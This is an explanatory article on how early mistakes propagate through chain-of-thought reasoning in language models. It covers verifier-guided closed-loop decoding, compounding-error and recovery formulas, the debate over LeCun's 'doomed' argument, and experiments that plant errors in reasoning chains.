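# Error propagation in chain-of-thought reasoning and verifier guidance during decoding

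## What open-loop and closed-loop reasoning mean

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a large language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. This raises accuracy on many arithmetic, commonsense and logic problems, but each step builds on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can carry through to the answer. Researchers call this error propagation. One family of remedies adds a verifier, a separate model or program whose judgements of the reasoning influence the text while the model is still writing. Reasoning without this feedback is called open-loop, and reasoning with it is called closed-loop. Both terms come from control engineering.

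### How a model writes a chain of thought

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) divides this process into stages and stresses that each reasoning token becomes part of the text that all later computation depends on.

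In early work, users got a chain of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt. Newer reasoning models produce one by default, in a separate stage before the reply. In both cases, tokens depend on earlier text in the same way. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes each reasoning token as depending on the problem and all earlier reasoning, and each reply token as depending on the problem, all the reasoning and the reply so far.

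A single token, such as "3", can't be judged right or wrong on its own, so work on verification groups tokens into steps, which are short segments of reasoning, usually a line or a paragraph. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) treats everything up to the next line break as one step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on its own line, which made the steps easier to separate. Solutions often have few steps. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, used fixed rules to split the output of a small mathematics model and found an average of 8.4 steps on competition mathematics and 10.5 on logic puzzles. Where one step ends and the next begins is a convention, and a long line can contain two or three operations.

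Two more terms follow from this. The generator is the language model that writes the reasoning, and the prefix is the problem plus all the steps written so far. The probability that a generator writes one particular chain of T steps is then a product with one factor per step:

p(chain | problem) = p(step 1 | problem) × p(step 2 | problem, step 1) × … × p(step T | problem, steps 1 to T−1)

Each factor is a product over the tokens in that step. The formula describes how likely the generator is to write something, given what it has already written, but not whether what it writes is true.

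Ordinary decoding appends tokens and never revises earlier ones. A model can write "wait, that is wrong" and redo a calculation, but the wrong line stays in the prefix, so later steps condition on both the mistake and the correction.

### A step that follows, and a step that is true

For example, a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens. It gives away 5 pens and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much money does it take in? Here is a correct chain beside one that has an error in the first line.

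| Step | Correct chain | Chain with an early slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the pens | 3 × 12 = 36 | 3 × 12 = 38 |
| 2. Take away the gifts | 36 − 5 = 31 | 38 − 5 = 33 |
| 3. Multiply by the price | 31 × 2 = 62 | 33 × 2 = 66 |

Suppose the generator writes 36 with probability 0.97 and 38 with probability 0.02, then carries out each later step correctly with probability 0.99, whichever number it wrote. The correct chain has probability 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.95. The chain with 38 has probability 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.02. These products differ only in the first factor. Once 38 is in the prefix, the generator reaches 66 about 98% of the time because it does the remaining arithmetic correctly.

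The step "38 − 5 = 33" follows from the text above it, but it is false as a statement about the shop, which has 31 pens left. Whether a verifier should flag the step depends on what it checks. A verifier that checks only the arithmetic on each line will correctly flag line one and pass the other two, while one that compares each line with the original problem will correctly flag all three.

Lightman and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by giving their verifier no labels after the first wrong step. That choice fits Fadeeva and colleagues' definition of a step score as the probability that a step is right given that the steps before it are right. The second line of the bad chain follows a wrong step, so its score has no defined meaning, although the verifier will still output a number. Other verifiers instead estimate the chance that the generator will reach the right answer from a given prefix.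 That chance is low for a prefix that starts with 38, even when the latest line is faultless.

A solution can also reach the correct answer through faulty steps. *General Purpose Verification* gives a worked solution about concert tickets in which one step is irrelevant, another contradicts the step before it and a third contains a subtraction error. The final total, 476 dollars, is still correct, so a check of only the final answer would accept the solution.

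### Open and closed loops

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* illustrates the distinction with a car's cruise control. In its simplified model, each degree of throttle adds 10 miles per hour on a level road. An open-loop controller uses only that rule, so for a target of 65 miles per hour it opens the throttle 6.5 degrees and leaves it there. On a road that climbs at 1 percent, the car slows to 60, and the controller does not adjust the throttle because it receives no measurement of speed.

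A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets the throttle in proportion to the gap between the target and the actual speed. The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 miles per hour instead of 5. But even in this idealised case, the closed-loop car settles at about 64.4 on level ground, where the open-loop car does exactly 65, because this simple controller would close the throttle if the gap were zero.

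Carried over to reasoning, the chain so far takes the place of the car's speed, a wrong step is the hill, and the verifier is the speedometer. Open-loop generation means writing the whole chain with no outside feedback before the end, which is the product formula above. Closed-loop decoding adds one item to what each step depends on:

p(step t | problem, steps 1 to t−1, verifier signals so far)

*Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability of a guided chain this way, with the verifier's signals as short written comments. The signal can also affect the chain without the generator receiving it. In the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, the generator proposes a candidate step, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on verifier scores. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (2024) names both routes, calling feedback "verifier-guided" when the verifier only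 selects among outputs and "verifier-aware" when its verdict goes into the model's context.

In the pens problem, a verifier used for selection gives "3 × 12 = 38" a low score. The system will probably discard the line and sample another, and the generator then continues from a prefix without the error. With written feedback, the generator receives a comment such as "check the multiplication". What happens to the bad line depends on the design. In *SAFE* (2026), a system for questions that draw on several documents, the generator revises a flagged step before continuing. In Guided Verifier, the flagged step stays in the history and the comment follows it, so the generator has to act on the comment while the wrong number is still in its context.

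A verifier is a less reliable sensor than the speedometer in the car analogy. The textbook treats the speedometer as exact, and speed is what the driver wants to control. A verifier only estimates whether the reasoning is correct, often using another trained model, and the loop pushes the chain towards steps that score well, which may not be the steps anybody wants. Thermostats have the same problem. One set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire can leave someone in the study uncomfortably cold.

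### Checking finished answers

Several popular methods are open-loop even though they use extra computation or a verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several complete chains and takes the most common final answer, without a verifier. If five chains for the pens problem end in 62, 66, 62, 62 and 60, self-consistency returns 62. Best-of-N also samples N complete chains, but a verifier scores them and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

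Voting and best-of-N both work on chains the generator has already written. If the generator writes 38 in most of its chains, voting selects 66. If it writes 38 in all of them, best-of-N probably has no good chain to pick, even with an accurate verifier.

A process reward model (PRM) is a trained verifier that scores each step or prefix of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the solution as a whole. A system with a PRM is closed-loop only if the scores arrive in time to affect later steps and the system acts on them. Lightman and colleagues multiplied their PRM's step scores into one score per solution and used it to choose among completed solutions, so the scores did not affect how any step was written. The same PRM could be part of a closed loop if a system consulted it after each step and used the score to decide how to continue.

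Revising whole drafts falls between these methods and step-by-step control. The model finishes a draft, a verifier reports what is wrong, and the model tries again. This is a closed loop whose unit is a full draft instead of a step. For some tasks the feedback can be perfect, which makes it possible to test how much feedback achieves on its own. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simple requirements for a text, such as an exact word count. After every draft, a program listed each remaining violation, and the models had eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for the weakest model to 99.8 percent for the strongest. The results show that a model can receive correct feedback and still be unable to act on it, though the figures do not transfer directly to reasoning problems because the tasks were writing constraints.

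### A model that checks itself

Ordinary chain-of-thought is open-loop in the sense that nothing measures whether the generated text is correct. A control engineer might object to the term because the model's output goes back in as input at every token, and Boman accurately describes this mechanism as feedback through generated tokens. But this feedback is like a cruise controller's log of its own throttle settings. Without a measurement of speed, the controller can't correct for the car slowing down on a hill.

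Reasoning models do reconsider as they go. *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking* (2025) identifies words such as "wait" and "hmm" as the places where a model tends to switch from working on the problem to assessing its work. If the model got 38 for 3 × 12 through an unlucky draw, a second attempt will probably give 36, but a model that has misread the problem may well repeat the misreading. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, review the evidence and conclude that even large models can fail to revise wrong reasoning without reliable external feedback. They add that the findings concern particular models, prompts and tasks, and do not show a general inability.

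A verifier's value depends on whether its signal carries information that the generator's own text lacks, and using a separate model doesn't guarantee this. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, observes that a loop whose verifier shares the generator's bias does no better than an open loop. The same holds for text. If both models misread the pens problem in the same way, the verifier will approve the misreading at every step. Conversely, a single model can get independent feedback by using an outside tool. *General Purpose Verification* used one language model both to write solutions and to check them, but for arithmetic the checker extracted the formula and ran it as code, so the result, such as 36 for 3 × 12, did not depend on which model wrote the line.

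### Where the vocabulary came from

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" came to language models through robotics. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, noted that in earlier systems a language model listed the skills a robot should perform but received no feedback on whether they had worked. They added reports of success and descriptions of the scene to the prompt and called this closed-loop feedback. In a simulated task of sorting blocks into matching bowls, success rose from 56 percent when the prompt included only a list of the objects present to 82 percent when it also included a running description of progress.

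*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) sorted methods for language-model agents into open-loop and closed-loop, and classed chain-of-thought as open-loop. In that paper, feedback comes from an environment, such as a simulated household that reports what the agent sees after each action. When a chain of thought has no such environment, a verifier has to provide the feedback instead.

In the same year, other researchers borrowed the concept of controllability from control theory. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) and *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) study which outputs a user can make a model produce by choosing the right prompt, a question that doesn't involve a verifier. A survey from that August, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), classifies step-level checking during decoding as "feedback-guided decoding". By 2026, Guided Verifier was applying the control terms directly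 to this kind of checking, contrasting an "open-loop rollout", in which the model works alone, with a "closed-loop control system", in which a verifier steers the model.

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" do not yet have settled meanings. Jiang and colleagues apply them to the revision of complete drafts. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) calls a policy open-loop if it follows a schedule fixed in advance and closed-loop if it adapts to the model's own internal state. The system it describes has no outside verifier.

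## Why an early wrong step spreads

One early mistake can ruin a chain even if the model never makes another. In the pens problem, writing 38 for 3 × 12 made the total wrong even though the later arithmetic was correct. Often the first mistake also makes new ones more likely. A model tends to write text that fits what it has already written, wrong answers in its context lower its accuracy on new steps, and its training may have given it little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. The damage over a long chain depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how often it recovers from them.

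### A false result becomes a premise

An error spreads only to the steps that use it. If the shop also sold 10 notebooks at 3 dollars each, the line "10 × 3 = 30" would be right whether the model had counted 36 pens or 38, but the wrong count would still make the combined takings wrong. A running total is the worst case, because every later total includes the earlier ones. If a model writes 86 where the total should be 84, every later total will be 2 too high unless the model makes an offsetting mistake or recalculates from the original numbers.

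Final accuracy therefore can't distinguish a chain with one mistake from a chain with 18. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by marking each new total against the model's own previous total. A model that has 86 and adds 5 to get 91 earns credit for that step, even though the true total is 89. This method measures the rate of new mistakes, which turns out to depend on earlier mistakes.

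### Staying consistent with the text so far

In 2023, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and offered 13 × 745 as proof. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, named this pattern snowballing. A model commits to a wrong answer, then supports it with false claims that it can identify as false in isolation. They wrote 500 yes/no questions each on prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, so the models committed to an answer before doing any reasoning. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right, and ChatGPT about 40%. When asked separately, in a new session, about the false claims from its own explanations, GPT-4 rejected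 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%.

In those last figures, the right verdict on every extracted claim was negative, so a model that tended to answer "no" would score well. That tendency could explain part of the result on prime numbers, where the original wrong answer was also "no". It can't explain the results on senators and flights, where the models first answered "yes" and then rejected the evidence they had given for it.

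Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. The error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. But in about 95% of the questions GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights leave city E, when only two do, and then chose the nonexistent flight in its next step.

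These models are old, and current reasoning models reason before answering by default. But the explanation Zhang and colleagues propose applies beyond yes/no questions. Training teaches a model to continue text coherently, and a coherent continuation of a wrong line is often wrong too.

### Wrong answers in the context

Sinha and colleagues tested this effect on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99, and then sent it one word per turn. The model had to look up the value, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be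 about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a near-perfect first turn, so the models were getting less accurate as they went along.

As the turns go by, the context gets longer and accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

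Larger models such as Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy still dropped as the history contained more errors. The researchers suggest that this happens because models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, so a history of wrong totals works like a set of examples of getting the total wrong.

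The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each reply. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. The system deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, so the models could ignore wrong answers from finished turns. That is easier than ignoring a wrong line in the chain they are still writing. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, however, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered one number in the opening step of a single chain, and a small reasoning model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5%.

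Telling a model to check itself did not work well. When Sinha and colleagues asked for a recheck of the previous total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first and then ran out of context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic errors in the recheck. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked much better, but this is only possible when the latest total contains everything the model needs. This result is a reason to remove a bad step in a closed loop rather than leave it in place with a comment, although the experiment did not compare those two designs.

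Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. The same researchers read annotated failures of language-model agents and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household) resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent can also repeat itself because it lacks a better strategy, and the researchers did not control the agents' histories.

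### Too little practice with wrong text

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so the prefix always comes from that text. When the model generates, the prefix is its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The problem predates language models and also occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert, for example from recordings of a good driver. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If a small error takes the program toward the edge, it has little to copy and is more likely to make a bigger error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the general principle, that long sequences of steps tend to amplify learning errors, as folklore in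 many parts of machine learning. It cites Ross and Bagnell (2010) for imitation learning and Bengio and colleagues (2015) for language models.

Suppose a program has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each step until its first mistake, and the task has 20 steps. If mistakes don't affect later steps, the average run contains 0.2 wrong steps. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 2. The average number of wrong steps grows in proportion to the length of the task in the first case and, as long as mistakes are rare, roughly with the square of the length in the second.

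Real models fall between those extremes. Human text includes plenty of corrections, and a prefix that contains 38 instead of 36 still closely resembles the millions of sums in the training data. The forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* includes the objection that text can differ from the training data without being false or incoherent. Developers also now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed as a remedy in 2015 because it trains the model on its own outputs and so gives it practice at responding to its own errors. Sinha and colleagues offer this training as one possible reason why the thinking models resisted wrong histories.

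### How fast errors compound

Let ε be the step error rate: the probability that the next step is wrong when all earlier steps are right. The first step is right with probability 1 − ε. The first two are both right with probability (1 − ε) × (1 − ε), and so on, which gives

P(all T steps right) = (1 − ε)^T

If each step independently has an error probability of ε = 0.05, the probability that all T = 20 steps are correct is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If any wrong step ruins the answer, a model that gets 95% of steps right will therefore fail on most 20-step problems.

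Under this formula, the chance of a flawless chain drops to one half after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) steps, or roughly 0.69/ε. That is about 14 steps when ε is 5%, 69 when it is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. Sinha and colleagues use the same algebra to argue optimistically that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like a tiny improvement on a short test, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

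This result depends on the assumptions that the per-step error rate ε stays the same along the chain and that no wrong step is ever repaired. Self-conditioning doesn't directly violate either assumption, because it begins only after a mistake and so can't affect the probability of an error-free chain. It does affect the steps that follow a mistake.

Assuming a constant step error rate ε can overestimate accuracy. In *How Focused Are LLMs?* (2025), Qi and a co-author gave leading models repetitive tasks, such as replacing letters by a fixed rule or adding integers. Beyond a certain length, accuracy fell much faster than the constant-rate formula predicts. Earlier mistakes cannot cause a model's first one, so the step error rate itself must have risen with length. *A model of errors in transformers* replaces the constant rate with a two-parameter formula, based on a basic noise rate and the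 number of plausible wrong tokens. This formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations.

### What recovery changes

Now suppose that a chain containing an error gets back on track with probability r at each step. Let p(t) be the probability that the chain is on track after t steps. It is on track after the next step if it was on track and made no mistake, or if it was off track and recovered.

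p(t+1) = p(t)(1 − ε) + (1 − p(t))r = r + (1 − ε − r)p(t)

If p(t) equals r/(ε + r), the next value is the same, because losses and recoveries balance. Any gap between p(t) and that level is multiplied by (1 − ε − r) at each step. The chain starts on track, so p(0) = 1 and the initial gap is ε/(ε + r). After T steps,

P(on track after T steps) = r/(ε + r) + [ε/(ε + r)](1 − ε − r)^T

With ε = 0.05, r = 0.1 and T = 20, this is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.85^20, or 68%. Setting r to zero gives back the earlier formula. The difference grows with length:

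| Recovery rate r (with ε = 0.05) | On track after 20 steps | On track after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 41% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

As a chain grows longer, the probability of success falls toward zero if the model cannot recover from errors. If it can recover, that probability levels off at a value that depends only on the ratio of r to ε. Starting from r = 0.1, doubling r or halving ε gives the same 80%. Whether long chains must fail therefore depends on r as much as on ε. A verifier can lower ε by keeping wrong steps out of the prefix, or raise r by prompting the model to repair them afterward.

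The two formulas treat corrected errors differently. If a chain writes 38 and then corrects it to 36, the first formula counts the chain as a failure and the second counts it as a success. The second formula is the useful one for someone who only needs the right answer.

A constant r is an optimistic assumption, though. Repair probably gets harder as more steps depend on the mistake, and the wrong line stays in the context even after a correction. Some errors may be impossible to repair, such as a misreading of the question that the model repeats every time it checks. If one error in ten were permanent, the 68% in the example would fall to 64%, then to 48% after 100 steps and about 2% after 1,000. Recovery slows this decline, but accuracy still falls toward zero as the chain grows unless every error can be repaired.

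### The argument that autoregressive models are doomed

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the no-recovery formula to argue against all autoregressive models, which generate each token from the tokens before it. A slide from a March 2023 debate at New York University is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". LeCun counts tokens instead of steps. In his argument, as reported in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, each token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, "assuming independence of errors".

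Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people run. At an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would have gone wrong after about 70 tokens, a short paragraph. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to data on how success varies with length, using systems where a strict verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, lets the model go back and try again. If the formula that allows recovery fits better, the comparison that matters is between autoregressive models with a verifier and those without one. The post reports no results.

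Whether an error takes a text out of the set of correct answers depends on how that set is defined. If a correct answer can't contain any false statements, "38, no, 36" is permanently outside the set, but if only the final answer has to be right, the same text is still inside. LeCun's conclusion requires either the strict definition or a separate argument that models rarely repair their mistakes.

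*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) offers another reply, drawing on earlier evidence to argue that errors cluster at "key tokens", the 5–10% of tokens where the model makes a real decision. If every token in a 1,000-token solution carries a 1% risk of error, the chance that the solution contains no error is about 0.004%. If only 50 of those tokens carry that risk and the rest are safe, the chance rises to 61%.

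This reply is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the gain comes from having fewer errors in total. If the same expected number of errors were concentrated in 50 tokens, each with a 20% risk, the chance of an error-free solution would be no better than before. When errors cluster within a chain, that chance still falls exponentially, but with the number of hard decisions rather than the number of tokens, and longer problems usually contain more hard decisions.

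More reasoning chains come out right when errors are concentrated in some problems than when they are spread evenly. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all 20-step problems and has an error rate of 10% per step on the other half. The average rate is 5%, but the model gets through 56% of the problems without a mistake, compared with 36% if every problem had a 5% error rate per step. An estimate based on a benchmark's average error rate will therefore understate how many long chains come out right.

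### How long tasks have become

The most direct reply to LeCun is that models now finish very long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated METR's measurements and added tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

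Under the no-recovery formula, each doubling of the horizon would mean that the error rate per minute of human work had roughly halved. The horizon can't show whether that happened, because it also rises when a model repairs more of its errors. The original METR paper lists greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes as the main drivers, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

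The time a task takes a human is also a rough measure of how many chances a model has to go wrong. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute, a model that succeeds on 90% of 3-minute tasks would succeed on only 35% of 30-minute tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily for longer tasks. The trend in time horizons looks solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although systematic errors in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

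These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that autoregressive models can't sustain long work, but they are much weaker evidence about open-loop reasoning, where the model gets no outside feedback. An agent on a software task gets feedback from its environment because it can run its code and read the error messages. Models do worse where no such check exists. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

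The running-total task offers a cleaner measurement for a model working alone. Sinha and colleagues also gave models a long list of words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Models that had to answer immediately, including DeepSeek-V3, could not get beyond six words. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5 never corrected a mistake, its error rate was about 1 in 10,000 steps. If it corrected some, the rate could be higher. However, each step was a lookup and an addition, and the model was given the whole plan at the start.

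## Testing whether a model recovers from a planted error

Final accuracy does not show how often a model repairs its mistakes, so researchers test recovery by planting errors. They take a chain that reached the right answer, alter one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model still gets the answer right, it has recovered. Published results range from almost complete recovery to a loss of 66 points, and much of that spread comes from differences in the planted errors and the baselines. Most of the evidence concerns small open-weight models, because users generally can't insert text into a closed model's reasoning.

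### Why correlation is not enough

In the simplest study, Liao and colleagues planted no errors and found that chains that started badly tended to end badly. They sampled 64 chains per problem from two small reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They treated the text before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often marks a change of approach. They cut the reasoning off there, made the model answer, and called the first step wrong if that answer was wrong. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, final accuracy was about 40 points lower after a wrong first step, and the correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60.

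Differences in problem difficulty alone could produce a gap like that. Suppose half the problems are easy, and on these the model gets the first step right 90% of the time and the final answer right 90% of the time. On the other half, both figures are 30%. Suppose also that, within any one problem, the first step has no effect on the answer. When all the chains are pooled, those with a right first step succeed 75% of the time and those with a wrong one 37.5%, a gap of 37.5 points due entirely to difficulty.

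Difficulty can't explain all of the real gap, though. Liao and colleagues also grouped the problems by how often the model solved them. In the hardest group, where the model solved each problem at most a third of the time, the gap was 43 points. If first steps made no difference, both sets of chains in that group would succeed at most 33% of the time, so the gap could not exceed 33 points.

Comparing chains for the same problem removes problem difficulty as a confounder. The model samples each chain at random, so chance decides which ones get a bad opening, much as in a randomised trial. But this comparison can't show which part of the opening caused the harm. A "wrong" first step in this experiment might contain a false line, follow an unpromising method, or stop too early to support an answer.

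An error can be common in failed chains without causing the failures. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the errors in DeepSeek V3.2's failed attempts at grid puzzles, then planted four of the error types in partial solutions. Repeated reasoning appeared in 33% of the failures, but planting it did no measurable harm. Breaking a puzzle rule appeared in only 4%, yet planting that error lowered performance by about 11 points. The most common label, at 76%, was giving up, which happened after the reasoning had already gone wrong.

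### What kind of error, and where

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran the basic procedure on three small models. They edited one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a correct chain, for example by changing a number, reversing a conclusion or asserting a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer.

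| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning puzzles) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained specifically for reasoning, let far fewer errors spread on the two harder sets. For Gemma, the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of error. Errors planted by changing a number spread in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a set of long arithmetic expressions. The size of the change hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as more than doubling it.

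These percentages are imprecise. Human annotators who checked a random sample put the rate on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The difference arose mostly because the scoring had marked some right answers wrong. The order of the three tasks stayed the same. Jia and Mu also point out that keeping only correct chains probably favours questions at the edge of a model's ability. A model may have answered such questions correctly by luck the first time, so even a harmless edit could lead it to a wrong answer.

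Errors planted earlier in Gemma's chains spread more often. The share that spread was 33.5% for errors planted a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. It also rose with the number of steps remaining, from 19.7% with one or two left to 41.0% with nine or more. If the model were equally likely to recover at each step, the share should fall as more steps remain, because the model would have more chances to recover. Longer chains often belong to harder problems, which may account for some of the rise, but the result also fits the earlier suggestion that errors get harder to repair as steps build on them.

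*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) argues the opposite, that late errors are more dangerous, and tests this by changing numbers and swapping operators in correct chains. This view is also plausible, because a late error leaves little room for repair. The two views may be based on measurements of different things, because the measured effect of an error's position depends heavily on where in the chain the answer appears.

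### Two experiments on bad first steps

Liao and colleagues went on to plant errors, and their two experiments gave very different results.

In one, the planted "first step" was a finished solution. The researchers took a correct reply, the write-up a model gives after its reasoning, removed the formatted answer and any sentence that only repeated it, and placed the rest at the start of a new round of thinking, followed by "Alternatively". For the wrong version, they changed the final result by 1 or 10. In one geometry problem, every line was correct up to m = 100 and n = 13, but the text then gave m + n as 103. With the wrong version instead of the correct one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 94.8% to 28.5%, the drop mentioned in the previous section, and Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

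The other experiment used LaBoR, a benchmark the researchers built from bad openings that a model wrote itself. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced up to eight first steps for each of about 100 competition problems. The researchers discarded any step from which it could already answer correctly, and any from which it or the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family went on to recover. That left 53 problems with one flawed opening each, and the openings averaged 1,355 tokens. Most of the eight models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points when they had to continue from the flawed opening instead of starting afresh, but the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing.

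The drops of 66 and 11 points can both be accurate because the experiments measure different things. The altered solutions give the model a wrong answer with a convincing derivation, and a model that accepts the derivation only has to copy the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote only about 1,100 further tokens on average. The 32-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged roughly 10,000 per chain on problems from the same competition, so the smaller model probably did not solve many of them again from scratch. A LaBoR opening contains no finished solution to copy, and the model still has to do most of the reasoning.

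The baselines differ too. The altered-solution experiment used a model given a correct solution as its baseline. The 66 points therefore combine the help from the correct solution with the harm from the altered one, and there was no run from the question alone to separate them. LaBoR does compare with the question alone, but its problems are so hard that the best model solved only 47.2%, and a model that rarely succeeds has few points to lose. With 53 problems, a drop of 11.4 points is about six problems.

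LaBoR's flawed openings may also be less flawed than the name suggests. The filter removes openings that lead to a right answer when the model has to answer immediately, so it can keep an opening that is merely unfinished. In one of the two examples the researchers annotated, the opening subtracts a length it should have added. In the other, one of the two listed mistakes is treating line segments as nodes of a graph, which is clumsy but not false.

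### When the answer stays in the text

Leaving an answer in the planted text is a common fault. Many studies corrupt parts of a chain to find out which steps a model relies on, and the chains in popular benchmarks usually end with a line such as "The answer is 62". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, separated the reasoning from that last line. Qwen 2.5-3B read finished solutions to 300 GSM8K problems, with the reasoning and the answer line each either right or wrong, and then gave its own answer. Its accuracy was as follows:

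| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Corrupting the reasoning made little difference as long as the last line was right. With correct reasoning and a wrong last line, the model repeated the wrong answer 56% of the time. Without the chain, it solved only 6% of the problems.

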